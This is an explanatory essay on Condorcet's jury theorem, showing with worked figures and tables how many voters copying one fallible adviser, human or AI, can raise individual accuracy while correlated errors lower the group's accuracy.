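# Relying on a single adviser: when copying a better-informed source makes a group more accurate, and when shared errors undo the gain

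## How a majority can be more accurate than its members

People often rely on someone else's judgment to settle a question. A patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis, and a voter who has no time to study a ballot measure follows a trusted newspaper's recommendation. An adviser is any source, human or AI, whose answer others adopt in whole or in part. Writers on juries and elections usually call such a source an opinion leader. People who take good advice are right more often. Yet when many people take advice from the same adviser, a vote among them can become less reliable than when each used their own, weaker judgment. The mathematics behind this effect goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how a majority's reliability depends on that of its members.

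A majority can be more accurate than its members even in a group of three. Suppose that three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 2/3 chance of being right, whether or not the others are. Estlund works through this case in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994). Exactly two of the three can be right in three ways, each with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, for a total of 12/27. All three are right with probability 8/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74, compared with about 0.67 for each member.

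If all three instead copy an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, each becomes more accurate, going from 0.67 to 0.70. But their votes are now always the same, so the majority is right exactly when the adviser is, and its accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.70.

Over 270 questions, the three independent people would on average all be right on 80, while exactly two would be right on 120, one on 60, and none on 10. That makes 540 correct individual answers and 200 correct majority verdicts. The three copiers would on average all be right on 189 questions and all be wrong on 81, which makes 567 correct answers and 189 correct verdicts. Copying therefore produces 27 more correct answers but 11 fewer correct verdicts, because a majority needs only two correct votes and the copiers cast three on every question they get right.

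### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's result generalizes the three-person case. Call the probability that a person answers a given kind of question correctly that person's competence, *p*. For an odd number *n* of people, all with the same competence, the smallest possible majority is *m* = (*n* + 1)/2, and the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{h=m}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^{h} (1-p)^{n-h}$$

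Each term is the probability that exactly *h* people are right, which is the number of ways to choose those *h* people times the probability of any one such outcome. The sum includes every value of *h* for which the right answer wins. By the theorem, *P* rises with the size of the group and approaches 1 if competence exceeds one half and members are right or wrong independently of one another.

Adding people can make a majority more accurate even when the new members are no better than the old. Suppose one person is right with probability 2/3, and two more people of the same competence join. The newcomers change the verdict only when both disagree with the first person. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 and overturn a right one with probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27. The difference, 2/27, raises the group's accuracy from 18/27 to 20/27, or about 0.74. Each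 later pair can change the verdict only when a single vote separates the two sides, and in those cases two people who are each more often right than wrong are more likely to correct the verdict than to overturn a right one. A fourth and fifth member raise the group's accuracy to 0.79.

The majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows because of the law of large numbers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, explain this with coins. A hundred tosses of a fair coin may well come out 60 to 40, while a thousand might come out 530 to 470. With more tosses, the gap tends to grow in absolute numbers but shrink as a share of the total. Voters with competence 0.51 behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted toward the truth. On average 51 percent of them are right, and the majority goes wrong only if chance lowers that share by more than a point. Among 250 voters the share typically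 varies by about three points, so chance often outweighs the one-point advantage. Among 10,000 it varies by about half a point. This is why Estlund gives a group accuracy of 0.62 for the 250 and 0.98 for the 10,000.

How quickly a majority's accuracy rises with group size depends heavily on its members' competence. If each voter has a 0.51 probability of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters has only a 0.737 probability of being right, as List and Goodin calculate. At an individual probability of 0.6, a group of 11 reaches 0.753 and a group of 101 reaches 0.979. At 0.8, 13 people are enough to pass 0.99, according to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), a review of the work that followed the economist Duncan Black's rediscovery of Condorcet's theorem in 1958.

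If every member is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as the group grows. At exactly one half, size makes no difference. Ten thousand voters at 0.49 would be right about 2 percent of the time, the reverse of Estlund's figure. In a small group whose members differ in competence, the majority can be right less than half the time even when the members' average is above one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of a group with one person who is always right and two who are right 28 percent of the time. Their average is 0.52, but the majority is right only when at least one of the weaker pair is, which happens 48 percent of the time. This problem fades in large groups, where an average above one half is enough to make the majority almost certain to be right, provided that the members judge independently.

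### What independence requires

Copying doesn't violate the theorem's competence condition, and may even make it easier to meet, but it damages independence. Independence fails when learning that one person was right changes the probability that another was. People can agree often and still be independent. Estlund insists that the theorem concerns whether people are right, not whether they vote alike. Two independent people who are each right nine times in ten will give the same answer 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for both right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both wrong).

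Two people who faithfully copy an adviser with competence 0.7 are each right with probability 0.7. But if one of them is right, the other is certain to be right too, so that probability rises to 1 and their judgments are not independent. If the adviser were infallible, their judgments would still be independent, because each follower's probability of being right would already be 1. That case has no practical use, but it shows that shared influence does not break independence by itself. Independence fails here because the adviser makes errors, which all the followers inherit together.

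Political philosophers have disagreed about how demanding the independence condition is. John Rawls thought that public discussion obviously made votes dependent, so the simpler kinds of probabilistic reasoning did not apply. Jeremy Waldron proposed a much more lenient test, under which independence fails only when one voter picks an option just because another voter did. Estlund argues against Rawls that common influences do not by themselves show whether votes are independent, and that some patterns of partial deference leave independence intact. I think the arithmetic of Estlund's two faithful followers also raises a problem for Waldron's test, since the two are always right or wrong together even though neither decides as they do because the other did.

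Votes can fail to be independent even when the voters never speak to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not remove common causes, meaning anything that affects several people's judgments at once. Jurors hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same room, which may be too hot. If one juror reaches the right answer, that is some evidence that the witnesses were honest and the room was comfortable, which makes it more likely that the next juror was right as well.

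The question itself can cause people's errors to be correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that one of two answers is usually easier to recognize when it is true. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, and that each juror is right 90 percent of the time when the defendant is guilty and 60 percent when the defendant is innocent, or 75 percent overall. Two jurors are then both right with probability 0.81 for guilty defendants and 0.36 for innocent ones, which averages 0.585. If their errors were independent overall, the probability would be 0.5625. The jurors' errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would, because innocent defendants are harder for all of them to judge. Shared causes of error like this one limit how accurate even a very large group can be, and an adviser whom everyone copies is the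 extreme case.

### Three things that copying changes

Copying affects individual accuracy (the average share of correct answers among the members), group accuracy (the probability that their pooled verdict is correct), and the chance that everyone is wrong at once. These can change in different directions. In the table, the same three people with competence 2/3 switch one at a time to copying the adviser, who has competence 0.70 and is right or wrong independently of their own judgments.

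| People copying the adviser | Individual accuracy | Group accuracy | Chance that all three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.037 |
| One | 0.678 | 0.756 | 0.033 |
| Two | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Three | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

When one of the three members copies the adviser, the group improves on every measure, because a slightly better judgment replaces a slightly worse one and the three votes are still independent. When a second member copies, the majority becomes less accurate. Two identical votes out of three always win, so the adviser now decides every question, whatever the third member thinks. If the third member also copies, the majority verdict gets no worse, but the chance that nobody holds the right answer triples. Each member becomes more accurate by copying, so nobody looking only at their own record would see a reason to stop.

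If all three copy a better adviser, one who is right 80 percent of the time, the group's accuracy rises from 74 to 80 percent, but the chance that all three are wrong still rises, from under 4 percent to 20 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the answers are used. A jury needs its joint verdict to be correct. Doctors who each treat their own patients don't combine their answers, so individual accuracy matters most for them, unless a mistake they all make at once does more harm than the same number of mistakes spread over different cases.

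### Questions with a correct answer

These measures make sense only if the question has a correct answer that does not depend on how the group votes. List and Goodin use this requirement to separate epistemic accounts of democracy, which value voting as a way of finding the truth, from procedural accounts, on which an outcome is right because a fair procedure produced it. Whether a defendant committed a crime clearly meets the requirement. Political choices are harder, and some critics hold that they express values or preferences and have no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that much depends on how the question is worded. British voters who are asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union are reporting a preference, but they could be wrong if asked whether membership is better for the country.

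List and Goodin extend the theorem from yes-or-no questions to questions with any number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. Their version holds even if each voter is right well under half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With three options and voters who choose the correct one 40 percent of the time and the others 35 and 25 percent, the correct option wins with probability 0.41 among 11 voters and 0.965 among 1,001.

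People could protect their independence by refusing all advice, but they would be less competent. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that he believes countless things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He argues that anyone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. This reliance on what others know, which he calls epistemic dependence, is unavoidable, so the useful question is how to depend on others. Hardwig argues that a layperson should usually defer to the expert, but he considers one layperson at a time. In a committee or an electorate, it also matters how many members defer to the same expert.

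## When one adviser beats the crowd

If everyone in a group copies the same adviser, the group's verdict is the adviser's answer. Whether this helps depends on how the adviser compares with the majority that the members would form under direct voting, where all of them vote on their own judgment. Copying changes nothing when the adviser and that majority agree. When they disagree, it corrects the verdict if the adviser is right and spoils it if the crowd is right. The gain, meaning the group's accuracy with copying minus its accuracy under direct voting, is therefore

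$$\text{gain} = P(\text{adviser right, crowd wrong}) - P(\text{adviser wrong, crowd right})$$

Suppose an adviser is right on 90 percent of questions, the crowd's majority is right on 85 percent, and both are right on 79 percent.

| | Crowd right | Crowd wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Adviser wrong | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

In every hundred questions, copying corrects 11 of the crowd's verdicts and spoils 6, which raises accuracy by 0.05. This equals the difference between the adviser's accuracy of 0.90 and the crowd's 0.85, because the questions that both get right cancel out. The gain therefore doesn't depend on how often the two are wrong together. Copying would correct 5 verdicts and spoil none if the crowd were never right when the adviser was wrong, and would correct 15 and spoil 10 if the two were never wrong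 together. The overlap in their errors does affect how many correct verdicts the group loses by copying, which it could keep if it could tell when to trust the crowd.

The identity holds however the errors arise, even if they are not independent. To decide whether to copy the adviser, a group need only look at records of disagreements. Copying improves accuracy if the adviser is right in more than half of them, and in the table the adviser is right in 11 of 17.

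### How large an independent crowd has to be

When the members of a crowd are equally competent and err independently, Condorcet's formula gives the size at which their majority becomes more accurate than the adviser. If each member is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 15 people is right with probability 0.787 and a majority of 17 with probability 0.801. An adviser who is right with probability 0.8 is therefore more accurate than the group of 15 but slightly less accurate than the group of 17.

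The table gives the smallest odd-numbered crowd whose majority beats the adviser. The figures for a competence of 0.51 are approximate.

| Adviser's competence | Crowd at 0.51 | Crowd at 0.6 | Crowd at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,770 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4,100 | 41 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 6,760 | 67 | 17 |

For crowds of more than a few people, the break-even size is close to

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

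where *p* is the members' competence and *z* is the number of standard deviations that matches the adviser's accuracy on a normal curve (0.84 for an adviser at 0.8 and 1.28 for one at 0.9). The crowd's edge over a coin toss appears squared in the denominator. Cutting that edge from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the required size by about a hundred, which is why 17 people become roughly 1,770. A committee of nine whose members are right 51 percent of the time has no chance against a good adviser, but an electorate with the same competence easily beats one.

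If the members do no better than chance, a crowd of any size is less accurate than an adviser who is right more than half the time, so copying that adviser improves the verdict. But if competence varies between members and averages exactly one half, the accuracy of a very large crowd can settle anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61, according to Grofman and colleagues, so only an adviser above 0.61 is sure to beat it.

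### Weighing the adviser's answer instead of copying it

A group can sometimes do better by giving its best-informed members extra weight than by copying one of them or weighting everyone equally. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a group of five in which two members are right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.6, and all err independently. If one of the best members decides, the group is right with probability 0.900, compared with 0.877 under a simple majority. The group reaches 0.927 if the two best members decide whenever they agree and a majority of the other three decides whenever they don't. The three weaker members improve accuracy under this rule because their votes count only when the stronger two disagree.

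The general rule gives each person a weight proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right:

$$w_i \propto \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

Lloyd Shapley proved this in unpublished work in 1979, and Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in 1982. Grofman and colleagues point out that the same theorem appears in William Pierce's 1961 engineering dissertation on making digital systems reliable through redundant parts.

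The reason the rule works is easiest to see before taking logarithms. Assume that both answers are equally likely at the outset, and that each person is as reliable when the truth is yes as when it is no. A yes vote from someone with competence 0.9 is then nine times as probable if yes is correct as if no is, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. For someone with competence 0.6, the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Because the votes are independent, the group can find the more probable answer by multiplying the factors of everyone who voted yes, doing the same for everyone who voted no, and picking the side with the larger product. No other rule that uses the same votes can do better, since this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes the calculation a weighted vote.

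An adviser who is right with probability 0.9 should decide alone in a group with five other people who are each right with probability 0.6. Even if all five disagree with the adviser, their combined factor is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, which is less than the adviser's 9. A sixth dissenter raises their factor to 11.4, so six people should overrule the adviser if they are unanimous. They are right only about 56 percent of the time when this happens, and letting them overrule the adviser raises the group's accuracy only from 0.900 to 0.901.

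Combining the adviser's answer with the crowd's helps more when the crowd is larger. With 17 others, each right with probability 0.6, the best weighting overrules the adviser when at least 12 of them disagree. Under this rule, the group is right with probability 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the adviser alone and 0.801 for a majority of the 17. With 41 others, the majority is about as accurate as the adviser, at 0.903, but the best weighting of both is right with a probability of about 0.95.

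A person's weight depends only on that person's competence, but whether it is enough to decide the outcome alone depends on the competence of the others. Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive Democracy* calculates that a majority vote among three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 is right 67.3 percent of the time. The group does better to let its best member decide, who is right 70 percent of the time. If the weakest member improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the other two together outweigh the best one, and a simple majority becomes the best rule, right 71.9 percent of the time.

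Copying the adviser may therefore beat a simple majority, but it can at most tie with the best-weighted pool that includes the adviser. This is because copying is itself one of the possible weightings, with all the weight on the adviser. The two tie, for example, when the pool also includes five people with accuracy 0.6.

A group needs to know its members' competences to use these weights, though rough estimates are often enough. In the five-person group above, weights of 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each weak one produce the same verdicts as the exact logarithms, because the same combinations of members win. A large misjudgment reduces accuracy. Suppose the adviser who votes alongside five people with competences of 0.6 has a competence of 0.7, but the group believes it is 0.9. The group lets the adviser decide alone and is right 70 percent of the time, whereas the correct weights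 would have made it right 74 percent of the time.

Without an answer key, a group can estimate each person's competence from how often they agree with the majority. Grofman and colleagues report that a person's agreement rate minus one half is roughly proportional to their competence minus one half. This works when people vote independently. But if most people copy one adviser, the adviser and the copiers will almost always agree with the majority, whether or not the adviser is competent.

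People can also approach the best weights by giving away parts of their votes. In *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi let the same five people transfer votes to one another. If votes can't be split, the best arrangement is for one weak member to delegate to one strong member, which gives an accuracy of 0.918. If votes can be split, the group reaches the maximum of 0.927 when each weak member keeps about 36 percent of their vote and divides the rest equally between the two strong members. Both arrangements are more accurate than direct voting, at 0.877, and everyone copying one strong member, at 0.900.

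### Evidence that misleads everyone

All these crowd sizes and weights assume independent errors. People who rely on the same evidence do not err independently, and adding more of them may add new interpretations of that evidence but no new evidence. Franz Dietrich and Christian List modelled this case in 2004. According to Pivato's summary in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), they found that a crowd drawing on a small set of fallible sources can never become more reliable than those sources, however large it grows.

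In a simple example, each person is right with probability 0.65 on nine questions in ten. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading and that probability falls to 0.35. Within each kind of question, people err independently. Their average competence is 0.62, but as the crowd grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones. The next table shows the size of the effect by comparing this crowd with one whose members have the same average competence and err independently.

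| People | Group accuracy, independent errors | Group accuracy, one question in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The misleading questions have little effect on a group of 11, but they account for all of a large crowd's mistakes, because individuals' other errors cancel out. An adviser with an accuracy of 0.95 would be less accurate than about a hundred independent people of this competence, but more accurate than a crowd of any size with shared evidence.

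To reach 0.95, the adviser needs evidence or skill that the crowd lacks. Even if it answered every ordinary question correctly, it would have to be right on at least half of the misleading ones, which it cannot do by reading the same evidence in the same way. An adviser that is merely better than each individual at interpreting the common evidence may beat a small group, but its accuracy has the same limit of 0.90 as the crowd's.

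You can't tell from the size of the majority whether the crowd is right, either. A large crowd splits about 65 to 35 in favor of the right answer on ordinary questions, and by about the same margin in favor of the wrong answer on misleading ones.

A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes this limit. It requires only that people's chance of being right exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, not that they always be more likely right than wrong. Larger crowds are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches the probability that shared circumstances make people more likely right than wrong, plus half the probability that the circumstances make both equally likely. In the example, this limit is 0.90.

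The ceiling on the group's accuracy disappears if every new member brings new evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on one patient, so more doctors provide more data. Even then, something about the patient's body might distort the results of all the tests at once. Most political questions are further from this ideal because voters rely on a limited body of public facts.

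Correlation also undermines the log-odds weights. Shapley and Grofman describe three people, one of whom is certain to be wrong, while the other two are each independently right with some high probability, say 0.9. Nobody knows who the wrong one is, and each person is equally likely to be that one, so each has a competence of 0.6. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The best rule is therefore to follow the majority when the vote is two to one and to do the opposite when it is unanimous. This rule is right 82 percent of the time, against 81 percent for a simple majority. The case is artificial, because real errors are more often positively than negatively correlated, but it proves that no set of positive weights is best for every pattern of dependence.

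Shapley and Grofman consider crowds that divide into blocs, with errors correlated within each bloc but not between blocs. They propose finding the accuracy of each bloc's best verdict, then weighting the bloc as if it were one person with that accuracy. Under this method, ten people who faithfully copy one adviser together get the same weight as the adviser alone.

### The effective number of judges

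Statisticians often express the cost of correlation as an effective number, meaning the number of independent judges who would be worth as much as the correlated ones. If *n* judges have errors of equal variance and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The average of *n* independent estimates has the variance of one estimate divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The formula gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges would produce an average with the same variance. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the same derivation for a decision maker who consults several experts.

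When the correlation is 0.1, ten judges are worth 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth 9.2. Adding more judges never makes the group worth more than ten independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution and found that the upper bounds on their combined precision tend to be remarkably low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models on one set of questions, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges.

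The effective number describes the variance of an average and does not directly give the accuracy of a majority. In the crowd with misleading questions, the correlation between two members' errors is only about 0.034, which limits the effective number to about 29. A second crowd might have members who are right with probability 0.71 on half of all questions and 0.53 on the other half. Their average competence is also 0.62 and the correlation between their errors is also about 0.034, so the two crowds have the same effective number at every size. But because the second crowd's members are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, the accuracy of its majority approaches 1 as it grows, while that of the first crowd never exceeds 0.90.

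In the first crowd, the share of correct answers in a large group drops to about 35 percent on one question in ten. In the second, some questions are harder than others, but the share stays above one half on all of them. A majority verdict depends only on whether the share is above or below one half, and an average correlation doesn't reveal that. A majority of twenty-nine independent people, each with a competence of 0.62, would be right with probability 0.907. That happens to be close to the first crowd's accuracy but is far from the second's. Before relying on an effective number, a group should also check whether some questions lead most of its members to the wrong answer.

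### The tension between competence and independence

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that defending the theorem's assumption of independent errors by looking at one question at a time moves the problem to its other assumption, that people are competent. The defence is that once the evidence, the discussion and every other common cause are fixed, the remaining differences between people are private, such as who slept badly or missed part of what a witness said, so their errors may be independent.

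Suppose an innocent defendant confesses in court to protect the real murderer. The judges' votes may be independent given this confession, but each judge is now likely to vote for the wrong verdict. An observer who sees that the evidence strongly favors guilt can infer that nearly all the judges will vote to convict, but learns from this only that the judges' competence on this case is close to either 1 or 0. To find out which, the observer would have to know whether the defendant is guilty, which would make the vote unnecessary.

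If the question is instead drawn at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials, the assumption of competence is much easier to defend, because most cases are not misleading and judges are presumably right more often than not. But the judges' errors are no longer independent, because one judge's mistake makes it more likely that the case is misleading. In the example with misleading questions, people's average competence across all questions is 0.62, but their errors are correlated. On a single misleading question, their errors are independent, but their competence is 0.35.

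Dietrich argues that arguments for the theorem often justify its two assumptions with different notions of probability, establishing competence over a whole class of questions but independence on a single question. People can be both competent and independent on a particular question, but normally nobody can know that they are.

A group choosing between an adviser and its own majority can fairly compare their track records over a class of past questions, but those records don't show whether the present question is one that the adviser, the crowd or both will get wrong. The gain identity applies only to the class as a whole. It requires neither of Condorcet's assumptions as long as the group measures the majority's accuracy directly, rather than calculating it from members' individual scores as if their errors were independent.

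### When correlated crowds still succeed

In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that a majority choosing between two options can still approach certainty of being right when voters' errors are correlated, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Covariance, like correlation, measures how far two people's errors go together, but it does not adjust for how variable each person's vote is. Pivato extends the result to choices among many options, numerical estimates and a large family of voting rules.

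In the yes-or-no case, Pivato's theorem has two main conditions. Whichever answer is correct, each person must be more likely right than wrong by at least some fixed margin. And the average covariance between two people's errors must shrink toward zero as the crowd grows. The majority's accuracy then approaches 1. (A third condition limits how erratic the voters can be, and yes-or-no votes always satisfy it.)

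The reasoning is close to the ordinary law of large numbers. Let *c* be the average covariance between two different voters and *v* the average variance of one vote. The share of correct votes then has variance

$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c$$

As the crowd grows, the first term shrinks to zero, with or without correlation, and the second approaches whatever value *c* settles at. If *c* also shrinks to zero, the share of correct votes settles near its expected value, which is above one half, and the majority is almost certainly right. If *c* does not shrink to zero, the share keeps varying from question to question however many people vote, and it may fall below one half. A crowd can still succeed in that case. The one that was right with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.53 does, even though its covariance stays constant across the whole class of questions.

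How much a crowd gains by growing depends on how the correlation between votes changes as people join. Suppose that people come in groups of ten, that each group always votes as one, and that different groups err independently. A thousand such people are worth 100 independent voters, and ten thousand are worth 1,000. There is substantial copying, but it stays within each group, and the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to the same group falls as the crowd grows. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of the thousand is right about 98 percent of the time. If every pair of people instead had a correlation of 0.01, a thousand would be worth about 91 independent voters and ten thousand about 99, and no crowd would ever be worth more than 100.

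Pivato applies the same idea to social networks. If people's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts, the covariance condition holds as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. This allows for a few people with enormous numbers of contacts, as in many social networks, because the average can still stay finite. The condition can fail if any two people have the same fixed chance of being connected, because the average number of contacts then grows in proportion to the population.

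Discussion need not ruin a large crowd's accuracy either. Pivato shows, in a model where people repeatedly revise their opinions toward those of others, that a crowd that meets the conditions before discussion still meets them afterward, as long as no one is too influential. Errors that offset each other help even more, and Pivato sees this as an argument for a free press and adversarial trials, which expose people to opposing views.

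This proviso excludes the influence of a single adviser with a fixed share of followers. Each new member of the crowd is as likely as the last to follow the adviser, so the average covariance does not shrink as the crowd grows, even if everyone follows only some of the time.

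## What happens when people follow an adviser only some of the time

Whether following one adviser makes a crowd less accurate depends on the follow rate, *f*, the probability that a voter adopts the adviser's answer instead of using their own judgment. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced the standard model of this situation, in which the adviser is exactly as competent as the voters. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of Many Minds*, allowed the adviser's competence to differ from the voters'.

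An adviser, who does not vote, is right on each question with probability *q*. Each voter copies the adviser with probability *f* and otherwise judges alone, with probability *p* of being right. Voters can't tell when the adviser is wrong, and each decides whether to copy independently of the others.

If the adviser is right, a voter can be right either by copying or by judging alone and reaching the correct answer. If the adviser is wrong, every copier is wrong, so only judging alone can succeed. A voter's chances of being right in these two situations are therefore

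$$a = f + (1-f)\,p \quad \text{(adviser right)}, \qquad b = (1-f)\,p \quad \text{(adviser wrong)}$$

For example, voters with a competence of 0.6 who copy half the time are right with probability 0.8 when the adviser is right and 0.3 when the adviser is wrong. Within each situation the voters err independently, so Condorcet's formula applies. If *M*(*x*) is the accuracy of a majority of independent people with competence *x*, the group's accuracy is

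$$q\,M(a) + (1-q)\,M(b)$$

### The threshold for large crowds

A large crowd is almost certain to be right if each member's chance of being right exceeds one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it falls short. When the voters are competent, *a* is always above one half, so the crowd gets every question right that the adviser does. It survives the adviser's errors only if *b* is also above one half, which requires

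$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

The threshold is 0.09 for voters with a competence of 0.55, 0.17 at 0.6, 0.29 at 0.7 and 0.44 at 0.9. If the follow rate is below the threshold, accuracy approaches 1 as the crowd grows. If the rate is above the threshold, accuracy approaches *q*, the adviser's own accuracy.

When the adviser is wrong, a little copying is enough to erase a correct majority. Suppose each of a hundred voters has a 60% chance of being right on their own. Without copying, about 60 would be right and 40 wrong. If a sixth of the voters copy the adviser, about 10 of the 60 switch to the wrong answer, and the vote is tied.

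The threshold does not depend on the adviser's competence. Below it, a large enough crowd would be right even if the adviser were always wrong. Above it, a crowd that would have been nearly infallible on its own is right only as often as the adviser, even if the adviser is less accurate than the individual voters.

This happens when the voters' errors are barely correlated. The covariance between two voters' errors is *f*²*q*(1 − *q*), which gives a correlation of about 0.02 when *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8 and the follow rate is at the threshold. Someone who measured that correlation might reasonably conclude that the voters were close to independent.

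Guillermo Owen proved an earlier version of the result in 1980 and called it "Think for Yourself, John". It is one of thirteen theorems collected in a review by Grofman and colleagues. In an example by Owen's co-author Scott Feld, the leader and voters all have a competence of 0.6 and the follow rate is 0.2, just above the threshold, and the majority is only as accurate as the leader. The review says this holds for groups of every size, but it is true only of large ones. By my calculation, a leader and four followers would be right 65 percent of the time.

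Copying also produces large majorities for wrong answers. With *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.5, about 70 percent of voters are wrong whenever the adviser is. Without copying, the typical majority is 60 percent and is nearly always right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that judges give weight to public opinion when opposition to a ruling is intense. Spiekermann and Goodin reply that a landslide may only mean that many people followed the same mistaken leader.

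The effect reverses for a crowd whose members are right less than half the time. With a competence of 0.45, a large crowd is almost always wrong on its own, so copying a wrong adviser can hardly make it less accurate. When the adviser is right, copying raises each voter's chance of being right above one half once the follow rate passes 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Above that rate, a very large crowd is right whenever the adviser is. With 1,001 such voters and an adviser who is right with probability 0.8, a follow rate of 0.2 raises group accuracy from under 0.001 to 0.80, although the average voter improves only from 0.45 to 0.52.

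### Groups of moderate size

The threshold applies to very large crowds. In smaller crowds, chance makes it less sharp, and some copying can help even when the follow rate is above the threshold. The next table gives results for voters with competence 0.6 and an adviser with competence 0.8.

| Follow rate | Individual accuracy | 5 people | 17 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
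| 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A group of five becomes more accurate the more its members copy the adviser, because the adviser is right 80 percent of the time and the group's own majority is right only 68 percent of the time.

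Seventeen people are about as accurate as the adviser if they never copy (0.801) or always copy (0.800), but their accuracy reaches 0.829 at a follow rate of 0.3 and 0.839 at a follow rate of 0.2. At 0.2, the majority's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.94 on questions the adviser gets right and falls from 0.80 to 0.43 on those the adviser gets wrong. The adviser is right four times as often as wrong, so the gain is larger than the loss across all questions. Partial copying here is a crude way to give the adviser extra weight without letting the adviser decide everything.

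A group of 101 has almost nothing to gain from copying, since its own majority is already right 98 percent of the time. Copying exposes the group to the adviser's errors, and at a follow rate of 0.5 its accuracy has fallen to 80 percent, even though individual accuracy rises with every increase in copying.

Whether any partial follow rate beats full copying also depends on group size. When nearly everyone copies, the group's vote differs from the adviser's answer only if a bare majority judge alone and all disagree with it. In a group of five, three dissenters can't outweigh an adviser who is right 80% of the time, because their combined odds are 1.5³, or 3.4, against the adviser's 4. In a group of seven, a bare majority is four, and their combined odds of 5.1 exceed the adviser's. Groups of seven or more can therefore do better than full copying by copying slightly less.

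### Why a more reliable adviser can do more harm

So far the follow rate has not depended on the adviser's accuracy, but people presumably listen more to advisers who are usually right. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) examines the consequences. It begins with voters who know their own accuracy and the leader's, and who vote for whichever answer is more probable given what they have seen. When a voter's own judgment conflicts with the leader's, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. All voters therefore copy a leader who is more accurate than they are and ignore one who is less accurate.

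Suppose each voter has a competence of 0.55. If the leader's competence is 0.54, everyone ignores the leader, and a large crowd is almost certain to be right. If the leader's competence rises to 0.56, everyone copies the leader, and the crowd is right 56 percent of the time.

This abrupt switch is unrealistic, so Cato and Inoue also let the follow rate rise gradually with the leader's quality. In their main example, the voters again have a competence of 0.55. Their follow rate is 0.20 for a leader who is right 80 percent of the time and 0.05 for one who is right 60 percent of the time. The threshold at this competence is 0.09, so the follow rate exceeds it only for the better leader.

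| Voters | No leader | Leader at 0.6, follow rate 0.05 | Leader at 0.8, follow rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 399 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

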